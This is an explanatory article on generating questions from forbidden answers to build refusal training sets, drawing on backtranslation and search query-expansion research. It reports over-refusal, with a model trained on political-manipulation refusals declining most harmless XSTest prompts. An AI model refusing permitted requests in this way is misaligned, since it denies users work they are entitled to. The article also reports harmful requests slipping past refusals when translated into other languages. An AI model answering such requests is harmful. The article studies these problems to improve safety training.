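# Generating questions from answers to cover what a refusal policy must refuse

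## What does it mean to work back from an answer to its questions?

Answer-conditioned question synthesis is a way of making training data for language models. A developer gives a piece of text to a generator, usually another language model, and collects questions to which that text would be a fitting answer. In safety work, the text is a target output, meaning a response that the developer's policy forbids, and the questions are candidates for a model to refuse. A question here is any user input, including instructions and requests.

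The reason for working backwards is how developers teach models to refuse. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers collect unsafe prompts, pair each one with a refusal or a safe alternative answer, and fine-tune a pre-trained model on the pairs. It also describes a side effect, over-refusal, in which the model declines questions that the policy allows. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI characterise refusal training as a binary decision about the prompt, where the model complies fully if the prompt is safe and refuses if it is unsafe.

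Any collection of such pairs is finite, and often small next to the rest of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists 2,268,468 examples for one fine-tuning stage of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Three safety datasets supply 89,642 of them, just under 4%, and some of those teach the model to answer harmless requests. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Most of what those users type will not match any training example word for word, so a refusal depends on the model generalising from the examples it has.

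Refusal training often generalises. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests while refusing few benign ones. But generalisation can be uneven. Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that ask for the same technical information, one in neutral words and one in words that suggest malice. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other.

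Refusal can also fail when a request is in another language. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated variants of 200 harmful English requests into dozens of languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translated variants. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, while Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 1% in both. So failure on unfamiliar questions is common but not inevitable. The comparison also doesn't establish that distance from the training data causes the failures, since translation changes how well a model understands the request.

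### A novel with a secret ending

A harmless case makes the idea easier to handle. A publisher runs an assistant that has access to the manuscript of an unreleased novel. Readers use it, and so do the publisher's staff after logging in. The policy says that the assistant must not reveal the ending to outsiders, and the target output is "the niece forged the will". Here are six questions that lead to it:

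1. A direct question: "How does the novel end?"
2. A yes/no question: "Did the niece forge the will?"
3. A request for a review: "Write a full review of the book, including the last chapter."
4. A question in another language: "¿Quién falsificó el testamento?" (Spanish for "Who forged the will?")
5. A question about a detail: "Whose handwriting does the solicitor recognise on the will?"
6. A question from a logged-in editor: "I'm editing the last chapter. Does the niece's confession to the forgery come too early?"

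Someone who writes refusal examples from imagination will immediately think of the first question, then probably several rewordings of it. The third and fifth are easier to miss because neither refers to the ending as a secret, and the review request doesn't mention the niece or the will. The writer is more likely to find them by starting from the forbidden sentence and asking what could have prompted it.

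The list also shows that a target output has to stand for a meaning, since its exact words may never appear in the answer. The fitting answer to the yes/no question is just "yes", which reveals the secret only when read with the question. In the review, the secret may take up one line out of fifty.

### Forward and reverse models

An ordinary chatbot is a forward model, which computes p(y|x), the probability of an answer y given a question x. A reverse model computes p(x|y), the probability of the question given the answer.

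There are two main ways to get a reverse model, and Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) built both in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*. One is to instruct an ordinary model to write a question that would result in a given answer. The other, which takes more compute, is to train a model from scratch on text in reverse order, so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens that come after it. Answers usually follow questions in written text, so a model trained this way processes the answer before the question. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained models the second way on 435 billion tokens. Given a short calculation about eating three eggs a day for seven days, their model produced the word problem that the calculation solves.

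Bayes' rule links the two directions:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

The term p(x) is the prior, or how common the question is before anyone looks at the answer, and p(y) is how common the answer is across all questions. For a fixed target output, p(y) is constant, so it doesn't affect how the questions rank.

The prior, p(x), makes a reverse model favor common questions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose "How does the novel end?" makes up 2% of the assistant's traffic, and a forward model would reveal the niece's forgery 30% of the time when asked it. The handwriting question makes up only 0.1% of traffic, but the forward model would reveal the forgery 90% of the time. Multiplying p(y|x) by p(x) gives 0.006 for the direct question and 0.0009 for the handwriting question. A reverse model that follows Bayes' rule will produce the direct question between six and seven times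 as often, even though the handwriting question leads to the secret more reliably. Rare questions stay rare in its output, which matters a good deal if the purpose is to find the ones people forget.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for recovering a question from its answer, using 371 ordinary trivia questions. A search that dropped the prior and maximized only p(y|x), the probability of the answer given the question, found strings that made the model more confident of the answer than the real question did, but the strings were close to gibberish. Sampling with the prior included gave much more fluent questions, though the model was slightly less confident of the answer. For training data this is mostly a gain, but users can type gibberish too, and a generator that samples with the prior will almost never propose it.

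The formula holds exactly for a single joint distribution of questions and answers, but in practice the forward and reverse models are separate approximations. The reverse model's prior over questions also comes from its own training text. A generator trained on web pages therefore favors questions that are common on the web, which may differ from the ones a publisher's customers commonly ask.

The other caution is that short answers are harder to work back from. Yin and colleagues note that the gap in uncertainty between the two directions depends only on how varied answers and questions are overall: H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(X), where X is the question, Y is the answer, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When answers are longer and more varied than questions, it is easier to guess the question from the answer than the reverse. But a target output of five words fits many different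 questions, and a few draws from a reverse model will show only some of them.

### The refusal region and the questions behind each output

The refusal region, R, is the set of all questions that the refusal policy says to decline in a particular deployment. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that share one base model but need different boundaries within the topic of politics. The paper treats the region to refuse as a subset of the topic, and the ideal policy as a function equal to 1 inside the subset and 0 outside. A trained model only approximates this function, with some probability of refusing each question. The publisher's assistant likewise has to refuse questions about the ending while still discussing the blurb, the price and the first chapter. For R to be well defined, each question x must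 also include the context that the policy depends on, such as the editor's login.

For each target output y, let G(y) be the set of questions to which a response that conveys y would be a fitting answer. All six questions above belong to G("the niece forged the will"). If Y is the list of target outputs, the hope behind the method is that

⋃ G(y) over all y in Y = R

The questions to refuse are exactly those that lead to some forbidden output. Working back from the outputs is appealing because Y may be far easier to write down than R. The publisher has perhaps a dozen secrets to protect but doesn't know how many ways there are to ask about them.

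The equation can fail in two ways. First, R may contain questions that are not in any G(y). Suppose the novel also ends with the detective's resignation, and nobody put that on the list. The assistant should then refuse the question "Does the detective keep her job?", but generating questions from the sentence about the niece, however many, will produce it only by luck.

The union may also contain questions that the policy allows, like the editor's. Training the model to refuse these directly teaches over-refusal, adding to the over-refusal that refusal training tends to cause even when every example is correct. López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. Its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that merely look dangerous, also rose, from 2% to 74%.

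### Type coverage, mass coverage and redundancy

Two numbers can describe how well a dataset covers R, and they can differ widely. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) draws the same kind of distinction in discussing Fisher's missing-species problem from ecology, where statisticians can estimate either the number of unseen species or their total probability.

Type coverage and mass coverage both require dividing R into K kinds of question. Type coverage is the fraction of the K kinds that have at least one example in the data. Mass coverage also requires a stated distribution of questions, such as the traffic the assistant actually receives, and is the share of probability that falls on kinds already in the data.

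In the novel example, suppose the five forbidden kinds of question make up these shares of forbidden traffic (the numbers are again invented): 70% direct questions, 15% yes/no questions, 8% questions about details, 5% questions in another language and 2% requests for reviews. A dataset with a thousand wordings of the direct question has a type coverage of 20% and a mass coverage of 70%. Adding one review request raises these to 40% and 72%. Generated questions are redundant when they add no kind of question the dataset lacks, so another thousand wordings of the direct question would raise neither figure.

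Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example with a similar gap in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*. They asked a language model one factual question fifteen times and sorted the replies into six distinct meanings. In their worked example, those six meanings hold 79% of the probability, and 21 unseen meanings are assumed to hold 1% each. Mass coverage is therefore 79%, while type coverage is 6 out of 27, or 22%. This pattern is typical of distributions with many rare members.

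Mass coverage under normal traffic is a fair guide to how often ordinary readers will stumble on the ending. Type coverage is more relevant for a journalist who has tried the obvious questions and is now looking for an unusual one. Neither number measures refusals, since a model may fail on a kind of question it has seen once, or generalise to a kind it has never seen.

Both also depend on how someone defines the kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found this in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. They first counted 14 activities as the kinds, then split them by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 44 and then 78. The share of probability in kinds with too few examples rose with each split, even though the recordings stayed the same. The same problem arises with questions. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 harmful prompts into 1.8 million harmful and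 benign variants by changing the language, the wording and the people or things named. These variants add a great deal of coverage if each language counts as a separate kind, but they are mostly redundant if only the underlying intent counts.

"Enumerate" is therefore a much stronger word than "sample widely". Nobody can list every individual question, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words. A claim to have enumerated R can only be about kinds of question, and it needs a fixed catalogue of kinds and some reason to believe the catalogue is complete. Sampling widely requires only that the generator's output be varied. Even a careful estimate of what remains unseen applies only to the process that did the sampling. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many useful prompt fragments its samplers had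 yet to find, and restricts the estimate to those samplers. A different process might find fragments that those samplers never would.

### The pipeline in four steps

Methods of this type differ in many details but share a basic order of work.

The developer first chooses the target outputs. For the publisher, this means listing the secrets: the forgery, the resignation and anything else the last chapter reveals. The method can be expected to find only questions that lead to the chosen outputs.

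The second step is to generate questions from each output with a reverse model. Because a reverse model tends to produce common questions, developers may ask it for different languages, formats or types of user. If the outputs are actually harmful, the model may also refuse to write questions for them. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that a well-aligned model is likely to refuse even to translate a harmful prompt.

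The next step is to filter the generated questions. Some, such as "What is a will?", will not lead to the target output, and others repeat what is already in the data. The filter also has to separate questions that the policy forbids from those it allows. The target output doesn't help with this, because the editor and the reader both want the same sentence.

Finally, the developer assigns the desired responses. The first five questions about the novel get refusals, perhaps with an offer to discuss the opening chapters, and the editor gets an answer. Coverage can be lost at this step too. López-Ávila and colleagues had the target model write its own refusals and used a second model to check them. A single attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 prompts (19.88% of the pool), and dropping those prompts could have removed the hardest examples. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions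 reduced the number of failures to 79.

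## What did backtranslation show about generating inputs from outputs?

Translation researchers generated inputs from outputs years before anyone tried it with chatbots. A translation system learns from sentences paired with human translations. Such pairs are scarce for most languages, while text in a single language is plentiful, and backtranslation turns the plentiful text into training pairs. Researchers had already tried the idea on older, phrase-based systems when Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, brought it to neural ones. To improve an English-to-German system, they took these steps:

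1. Train a reverse model, from German to English, on the existing pairs.
2. Take real German sentences and translate them into English with the reverse model.
3. Pair each machine-made English sentence with the German sentence it came from.
4. Train the English-to-German model on these pairs and the human-translated ones together.

The English inputs are synthetic, but humans wrote the German that the final model learns to produce.

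Sennrich and colleagues generated English sources for 3.6 million German sentences and added the resulting pairs to 4.2 million human-translated ones. A single model's BLEU score rose from 19.9 to 22.7 on one news test set and from 22.8 to 25.7 on another. (BLEU measures how far a translation's word sequences overlap with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.) When they paired German sentences with a one-word placeholder instead of an English sentence, the gain was only 0.4 to 0.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore depended on having a plausible input, not just on training on more German.

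In a test with no new outputs, generating a second Turkish source for each English sentence already in a Turkish-to-English system's training data raised the score by 1.7 points on average. Adding new English text with generated sources raised it by 2.7 points. Extra inputs for existing outputs can evidently help, although part of the gain probably came from reducing overfitting, which was a problem with only 320,000 training pairs.

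The reverse model didn't have to be very good. Sennrich and colleagues compared reverse models whose scores differed by 6 points, and the final systems trained with them differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. They had expected backtranslation to tolerate errors better than self-training, where a model learns from machine-generated outputs.

Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, tested this contrast on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model that knew very little Odia, which is spoken in eastern India. Without any human-translated pairs, backtranslation raised a character-overlap score for translation into Odia from 7.2 to 19.4. Training the model on its own translations instead cut the score to 0.5, and after three rounds 99% of the outputs contained no Odia script. Both methods used the same single-language text and the same model to translate it, but backtranslation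 put the machine's mistakes in the training inputs, while the other method put them in the training outputs.

### The most probable input or a varied one?

A reverse model gives some probability to every possible source sentence, so the developer needs a way to choose one. Early work mostly used beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising partial sentences at each step and returns the highest-scoring full sentence it finds. Sampling instead draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities.

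In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), Edunov, Ott and colleagues compared the options on English-to-German translation. They started from about 5 million human-translated sentence pairs and added 24 million German sentences, each with one generated English source. One variant added noise to the beam search results by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler and shuffling words by up to three places. The table gives the average BLEU score over five test sets and the perplexity of the generated English under a separate language model. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

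| How the English sources were made | Average BLEU | Perplexity of the sources |
|---|---|---|
| No generated pairs | 31.00 | – |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest words | 32.94 | 87 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search with noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |

The most probable source sentences, those found by beam search, were the least useful. Edunov and colleagues attribute this to the sentences being too regular. The perplexities are weak evidence for that, since human-written English scored 75, barely higher than beam search output. The training measurements are more convincing, because the forward model fitted the beam search pairs almost immediately, which suggests it had little left to learn from them. Noised sentences did about as well as sampled ones despite being far from anything a person would write, so realism can't explain the difference.

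Edunov and colleagues also tested how close generated inputs came to real ones. They took pairs with human-written English sources and replaced the English with sampled English. The generated sources produced 83% of the gain from the real ones on news text and 67% on a mixed set of texts.

Sampling lost its advantage over beam search when the reverse model was poor. Beam search gave better results when the model had only 80,000 human-translated pairs to train on. Bathla and colleagues saw the same with 1,000 pairs. Their translations into Odia scored 72.6 out of 100 for quality with beam search and 66.3 with sampling.

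Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation*, explained why the choice matters by starting from what the forward model minimizes in training. Leaving out a correction for sentence length, this is

L = − Σ_y Pr(y) Σ_x Pr(x|y) log p(y|x)

where x is the source sentence, y is the target sentence and p(y|x) is the forward model. Real target text supplies examples of y in roughly the right proportions. Nobody knows the true distribution of sources, Pr(x|y), so the developer substitutes q(x|y), the distribution that the generation method produces. Beam search makes q equal to 1 for a single sentence and 0 for all others. Unrestricted sampling makes q equal to the reverse model's own distribution.

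In theory this favors sampling, because a sentence usually has many valid translations. But sampling relies on the reverse model's low probabilities being right, and beam search never uses those. Graça and colleagues found that label smoothing, a common training technique that spreads a little probability over the whole vocabulary, moved about 7% of the probability to words outside the hundred most likely. If each draw carried that risk independently, a twenty-word sentence would have about a three-in-four chance of containing at least one such word. In one of their examples, the input was a short sentence about a long saga full of surprises. The sampled translation got the saga right, then added an unrelated passage that mentioned showers, palaces, golf and diesel.

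In their controlled experiment, Graça and colleagues trained the reverse model on a million pairs and generated sources for 4.9 million target sentences whose real sources they had held back. Unrestricted sampling scored 0.5 to 2.2 BLEU points lower than beam search on all three test sets. Excluding words with a probability below 10% closed nearly all of that gap, and on two of the sets scored slightly higher than beam search.

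With label smoothing removed, the sampled sources matched the real ones almost exactly on two overall statistics, yet the final model still did worse than with restricted sampling. Inputs that resemble real ones in aggregate can therefore still make poor training pairs. Graça and colleagues attribute the worse result to the final model spreading its own probabilities too thinly.

The two papers disagree about unrestricted sampling. The number of human-translated pairs doesn't explain the disagreement, since Edunov and colleagues found that sampling worked better with as few as 640,000 pairs. The amount of generated text may partly explain it. Each target sentence gets only one generated source, so Graça and colleagues expect sampling to represent the range of possible sources well only over a large corpus.

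Burchell, Birch and Heafield (2022), in *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, distinguished lexical diversity (variety in words and spelling) from syntactic diversity (variety in sentence structure). For English–Turkish and English–Icelandic, they generated three sources for each of 3 million target sentences. The best method overall was nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely words that together make up a set share of the probability, here 95%. Adding its output to human-translated pairs raised BLEU by an average of 2.88 points over using those pairs alone, compared with 2.24 for ordinary beam search with one source per sentence. Unrestricted sampling produced more variety but did slightly worse, and its output contained a great many made-up words.

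To isolate the effect of structure, Burchell and colleagues also fine-tuned reverse models to favor particular sentence patterns. The Icelandic results are the most informative. In Icelandic, the fine-tuned models matched nucleus sampling on structural variety but produced less varied wording, and the final system did worse, so wording seems to matter more than structure. The paper presents this only as a hypothesis, and it can't be confirmed from the Turkish results because the fine-tuned models there produced less variety of both kinds.

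They also compared two ways of producing 9 million sentence pairs. Three sampled sources for each of 3 million sentences often beat one beam search source for each of 9 million sentences. So it can be better to generate more inputs per output than to collect more outputs, as long as the inputs differ enough and still mean the same thing as the output.

### From sentences to instructions

Chatbot developers have a similar shortage. They have few pairs of instructions and good responses, but the web is full of text that would make a good response to some instruction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, treated web text the way translators had treated German news. They trained a reverse model by fine-tuning LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs, and used it to write instructions for 502,133 passages of web text. (The name backtranslation has also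 spread to a defence that infers a prompt from a model's response, which is a separate use.)

They then filtered the generated pairs, a step they call self-curation. They fine-tuned the same base model on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal direction and had it rate each generated pair on a five-point scale. They trained on only the best-rated pairs, had the improved model rate all the pairs again, and trained a second time. They ultimately kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

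Curation mattered more as the data grew. Adding more unfiltered pairs didn't improve the model, and without the human-written pairs it sometimes made the model worse. Adding more curated pairs kept improving it. This is probably because faults in the generated pairs don't average out. Some of the web text was a poor response to any instruction, and some instructions didn't fit their text. A larger unfiltered dataset has the same proportion of these faults, while the 3,200 good human-written pairs become a smaller share of the total.

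The filter was rough. An expert labelled 250 pairs and rated a fifth of them high quality. Only 44% of the pairs the first model picked were high quality, rising to 52% for the second model. Training on the selected pairs still helped, but curation may also narrow the data. The average instruction length fell from 352 characters before curation to 115 after, closer to the 148 of the human-written examples, although the remaining instructions included kinds of task that those examples lacked. A developer who wants unusual questions has some reason to worry that such a filter will remove them.

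Later work rewrote the responses as well as filtering the pairs. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot the generated instruction and the web text, and asked it to rewrite the text as a better response. They measured the results by win rate, the share of test questions on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. With 51,200 pairs, filtering alone gave 87.4%, rewriting alone 90.5%, and both together 91.7%. The web text still contributed something, because on a smaller set of instructions, rewritten responses gave 90.2%, while responses that the same chatbot wrote without seeing the text gave 87.6%.

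Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *REInstruct*, found a larger effect. With 8,000 generated pairs, their win rate was 63.8% with rewriting and 49.2% without it, below the 61.7% they got from the human-written pairs alone. Rewriting also helped them find and discard some bad instructions, because the rewriting model would output an apology when the text didn't contain an answer.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later variant of backtranslation in which a model first answers the generated instruction unaided, then revises its answer using the web text. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) drops the human-written pairs and trains the forward and reverse models together. *HSS-Synth* (2026) adds a persona to each generated instruction for variety, and checks that answering the instruction leads back to the original text.

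In *FineInstructions*, the most ambitious version so far, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) produced more than a billion pairs and used them to train models from scratch. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and matched these to documents that could answer them, instead of letting a reverse model make up the instructions. At least 80% of each answer had to come straight from the document. On three benchmarks of response quality, these models did better than models trained on the documents in the usual way.

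The templates partly address the problem of a reverse model's prior, since each question takes its form from real queries. They wouldn't carry over directly to refusal data, because Patel and colleagues removed harmful queries before making the templates, which probably also removed some of the forms that harmful requests take.

### When the target text is thrown away

Refusal training breaks with this tradition in what it does with the target text. In backtranslation, the model learns to produce that text. In refusal training, the developer discards it once it has yielded a question, and puts a refusal in its place. The two training objectives are

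−log p(y|x̂) and −log p(r|x̂)

where x̂ is the generated input, y is the original text and r is a refusal.

Suppose a reverse model starts from "the niece forged the will" and generates "Who is the niece?", which the publisher's blurb already answers. The question and the sentence would be a poor match in backtranslation, but the sentence is at least about the niece and is still good English. Pairing the same question with a refusal teaches the assistant to refuse something the policy allows. The refusal may be well written, but it is the wrong response to that question. Refusals are also much alike, so the model has to learn nearly everything about where to refuse from the questions, whereas a translation system learns something from millions of different target sentences even when the sources are clumsy.

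Errors in the question therefore matter more, but some are still harmless. If noise turns "How does the novel end?" into "How novel the end does?", the assistant should still refuse. The finding that noisy inputs help could apply to errors like this. It is less likely to apply to unrestricted sampling, which can change the question's subject so that it may no longer need a refusal.

The translation results also give little evidence about type coverage. All the correct sources for a German sentence mean roughly the same thing, so even the most varied sampling mainly produces rewordings. Questions that lead to a forbidden output can differ in meaning, as the question about the solicitor and the request for a review do, so a generator could do very well by translation standards and still miss both.

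Two of the instruction experiments resemble refusal training more closely than the others, because they discarded the original text and kept only the questions. Nguyen and colleagues took 12,800 instructions from each of several datasets, discarded the responses and had one chatbot write new ones. Models trained on the backtranslated instructions did better than models trained on two other kinds of machine-written instructions, Alpaca and Self-Instruct. They did worse than models trained on questions that people had asked ChatGPT, even after the researchers matched the length of the instructions. The backtranslated instructions also had fewer distinct three-word sequences than the human ones.

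Chen and colleagues had a model trained only on the human-written pairs answer the generated instructions. A new model trained on those answers had a win rate of 59.8%, slightly below the 61.7% from the human-written pairs alone. New questions didn't help when the model could already produce the answers. This result doesn't rule out a benefit for refusal training, because a refusal can be new to a model that would otherwise have answered. But it suggests that questions the model already refuses will add little.

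## How many different questions does one text yield?

Search engines give better evidence than translation does about how many different questions lead to one text. A passage in a search index can answer several questions, and since 2019 researchers have used language models to generate those questions and so make the passage easier to find.

Many search engines pick their first candidates by matching words, so they miss a document if its author and the person searching for it use different words. Researchers call this the vocabulary mismatch problem. Nogueira (2019), in *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval*, compares the user to a tourist who has to learn a city's street names and landmarks before asking for directions. Document expansion reduces the problem by adding likely search words to each document before indexing.

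In *Document Expansion by Query Prediction*, Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) chose words to add to passages by predicting what users would ask. Their method, doc2query, is answer-conditioned question synthesis with a passage as the answer. They trained a model to generate queries from passages, using about 500,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages built from queries to the Bing search engine. They then generated ten queries for every passage and appended them to its text. A search engine indexed the longer passages and searched them with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

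One passage gave the monthly temperatures, sunshine and rainfall in Washington DC without using the word "weather". The model predicted the query "weather in washington dc", which added the missing word. The real user whose query led to that passage had asked about the temperature.

The usual score on MS MARCO is the reciprocal rank at 10, averaged over all test queries. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10, or 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. Doc2query raised the average from 0.184 to 0.215.

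The generated queries helped by adding new words to the passage and by repeating words already in it. Excluding common words like "the", 69% of the queries' words came from the passage and 31% were new. Adding only the new words raised the score to 0.188 and adding only the copied ones raised it to 0.197, so much of the benefit came from repetition. BM25 gives more weight to a word that occurs more often, and the copied words were mostly the important ones.

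Later that year, Nogueira and Lin (2019) replaced the reverse model with T5, which was pretrained on a large amount of general text, in *From doc2query to docTTTTTquery*. They also tried appending up to 80 queries to each passage.

| Queries per passage | Reciprocal rank at 10 | Relevant passages found in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.184 | 85.3% |
| 5 | 0.259 | 92.9% |
| 10 | 0.265 | 93.9% |
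| 20 | 0.272 | 94.4% |
| 40 | 0.277 | 94.7% |
| 80 | 0.278 | 94.5% |

The first five queries produced about 80% of the total gain in reciprocal rank, and going from 40 to 80 made almost no difference. The older model's results had peaked at only ten queries. Nogueira conjectured that fewer than ten gave too little variety, while more than ten added noise and diluted the original text. If a better generator moves the plateau, then the plateau depends on the generator as well as the passage, and it doesn't show that a passage yields at most a few dozen different questions.

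The test queries are also too sparse to show why the scores stayed flat between 40 and 80. The development set has 6,980 queries with about 1.1 relevant passages each, so fewer than one passage in a thousand has a test query, and most of those have just one. A generated query about something that no test user asked doesn't raise the score, however different it is from the others. The generator may have run out of new questions, or it may still have been finding new ones that weren't in the test.

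### Invented and repeated queries

Generated queries have two common faults. Some are invented, meaning the passage doesn't answer them, and some are repeated, meaning they duplicate another generated query. A set of 80 queries can have many repeated queries and no invented ones, or the reverse.

*Doc2Query--* (Gospodinov, MacAvaney and Macdonald, 2023) gives an example of generated questions that nearly repeat each other and that the source passage doesn't answer. The passage says that barley was one of the first cultivated grains and is a staple in Tibet, but not where people first grew it. The T5 model still generated queries about where barley originated, where people first used it, and where they first grew and ate it. The researchers rated each query 1 out of 3 for relevance.

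To remove the invented queries, they used a separate relevance model, which estimates how well a passage answers a query, to score each of the 80 queries that the T5 model had generated for each passage. They kept the highest-scoring 30% across the whole collection and indexed the passages with only those queries.

| What the engine indexed | Reciprocal rank at 10 | Index size |
|---|---|---|
| Passages alone | 0.185 | 0.71 GB |
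| With 40 queries each | 0.277 | 1.17 GB |
| With 80 queries each | 0.279 | 1.41 GB |
| With the best 30% of the 80 queries | 0.323 | 0.95 GB |

Throwing away 70% of the queries improved the score by 16%, made the index a third smaller and reduced the average search time from 30 milliseconds to 23. The researchers chose the cut-off using these same test queries, but the improvement on a separate set was just as large, from 0.267 to 0.316. Two other relevance models gave smaller improvements, to 0.311 and 0.293. On two small collections with many more relevance judgements per query, the differences weren't statistically significant.

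Scoring queries to filter them takes time that could go into generating more, so Gospodinov and colleagues compared the two approaches. Generating and filtering 40 queries per passage took 214 hours on a graphics processor. Generating 68 unfiltered queries per passage took about as long but gave a score 12% lower. On a smaller scale, matching the score of five filtered queries took 31 unfiltered ones and almost three times the processor time. They also tried filtering by the generator's own probabilities, which didn't work.

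The filter keeps a query q for a document d if

s(q, d) ≥ t

where s is the relevance model's score and t is the threshold. The score depends on one query and one document, and the other queries don't enter into it. If the generator writes the same good query twenty times, all twenty copies get the same score and all twenty stay. The filter therefore removes invention and leaves repetition. It may even make repetition worse, if queries about a passage's main point tend to score higher than queries about its details.

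A single threshold for the whole collection may also leave one passage with most of its 80 queries and another with none. A developer who filtered questions this way for a list of forbidden outputs could end up with no questions for some outputs, and would do better to set a minimum number of questions for each.

The filter also depends on how well the relevance model handles the subject. In *Doc2Query++*, Kuo, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested it on five collections from other fields, including medicine, finance and debate, comparing 30 unfiltered queries per document with about 30 that had survived the filter. They measured nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. With keyword search, the unfiltered queries scored higher on all five collections. The difference was tiny on four, but on the debate collection the score was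 0.348 without the filter and 0.331 with it. Kuo and colleagues think the filter had learned to judge relevance on MS MARCO and was discarding useful variety elsewhere.

### Steering the generator towards what is missing

Standard search scores don't penalise repetition, so it is easy to overlook. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoverageBench* that test collections judge each document's relevance separately, so ten results about the same aspect of a topic can score very well. *CoverageBench* instead lists the distinct pieces of information that a complete answer needs and counts how many the results contain. This is type coverage applied to search results. To apply it to generated questions, a developer needs a list of the kinds of question, and researchers have built such lists in several ways.

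Kang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Scientific Document Retrieval with Concept Coverage-based Query Set Generation*, define coverage as the share of a scientific paper's concepts that the queries touch. Their method, CCQGen, works as follows:

1. Draw up candidate concepts for the paper, using broad topics from a published taxonomy of academic fields and specific phrases from the text.
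2. Have a language model pick the candidates that fit the paper. Choosing from a list leaves it less room to invent concepts.
3. Add related terms that the paper itself doesn't use.
4. Generate a query, check which concepts the queries so far have covered, and ask for the next query to be about the ones still missing.

In one example, a paper proposes a new way to generate music playlists. Without steering, the first three queries all mentioned the paper's main technique, a song-to-playlist classifier. With steering, the second was about how to recommend songs from outside the usual set, and the third was about using features of the audio.

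Telling the model to vary its terms and avoid redundancy didn't reliably help. The model mostly swapped common words, such as "enhance" for "advance", without adding new concepts. Kang and colleagues report that CCQGen significantly improved both the queries and the search results over existing prompting methods. The experiment is more relevant to refusals than most work on search because the queries were used to train a search model, which learned little from repeated queries.

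CCQGen needs a taxonomy, which exists for computer science but not for most subjects. Doc2Query++ replaces it with topics found in the text. It groups similar sentences from the whole collection into clusters, and a document's topics are the clusters its sentences fall into. A language model gives each cluster a readable label, then picks ten keywords for the document from a pool of keywords taken from both the clusters and the document itself. Kuo and colleagues combined the two sources because cluster keywords alone could be badly wrong. For instance, an article about a method of trading shares could land in a cluster about cryptocurrency and pick up "bitcoin" and "mining".

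The model then receives the document, the topic labels and the keywords, and writes queries in batches of three until it has 30. Kuo and colleagues found that when it wrote one query at a time, it often left topics out. Unlike CCQGen, their method doesn't check between batches what is still missing, so later batches may repeat earlier ones.

They also tested whether enough unsteered queries would cover everything. On the collection of financial questions, they appended up to 600 queries per document from the older T5 generator. The nDCG@10 peaked at 0.290 with around 100 queries and then fell, while 30 steered queries scored 0.297.

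This comparison overstates the effect of steering, since the steered queries came from a newer and larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same model with six examples in its prompt but no steering scored 0.288 with 30 queries. Steering raised that score by about 0.01 and the share of relevant documents found in the top 100 from 58.6% to 62.0%. With keyword search, Doc2Query++ scored highest on all five collections, but it led by only 0.0003 on the debate collection. The fall after 100 queries may be specific to search, where each extra query lengthens the document and dilutes its original words.

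A more direct measure in the same paper is topic recall:

topic recall = (document's topics that the queries reach) / (document's topics)

Higher topic recall was associated with better search results when the engine compared documents and queries using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. With keyword search, the relationship was weak or negative. Kuo and colleagues suggest that queries about minor topics add new words that dilute the document's main ones. Covering more of a text therefore doesn't always help the system that uses the questions.

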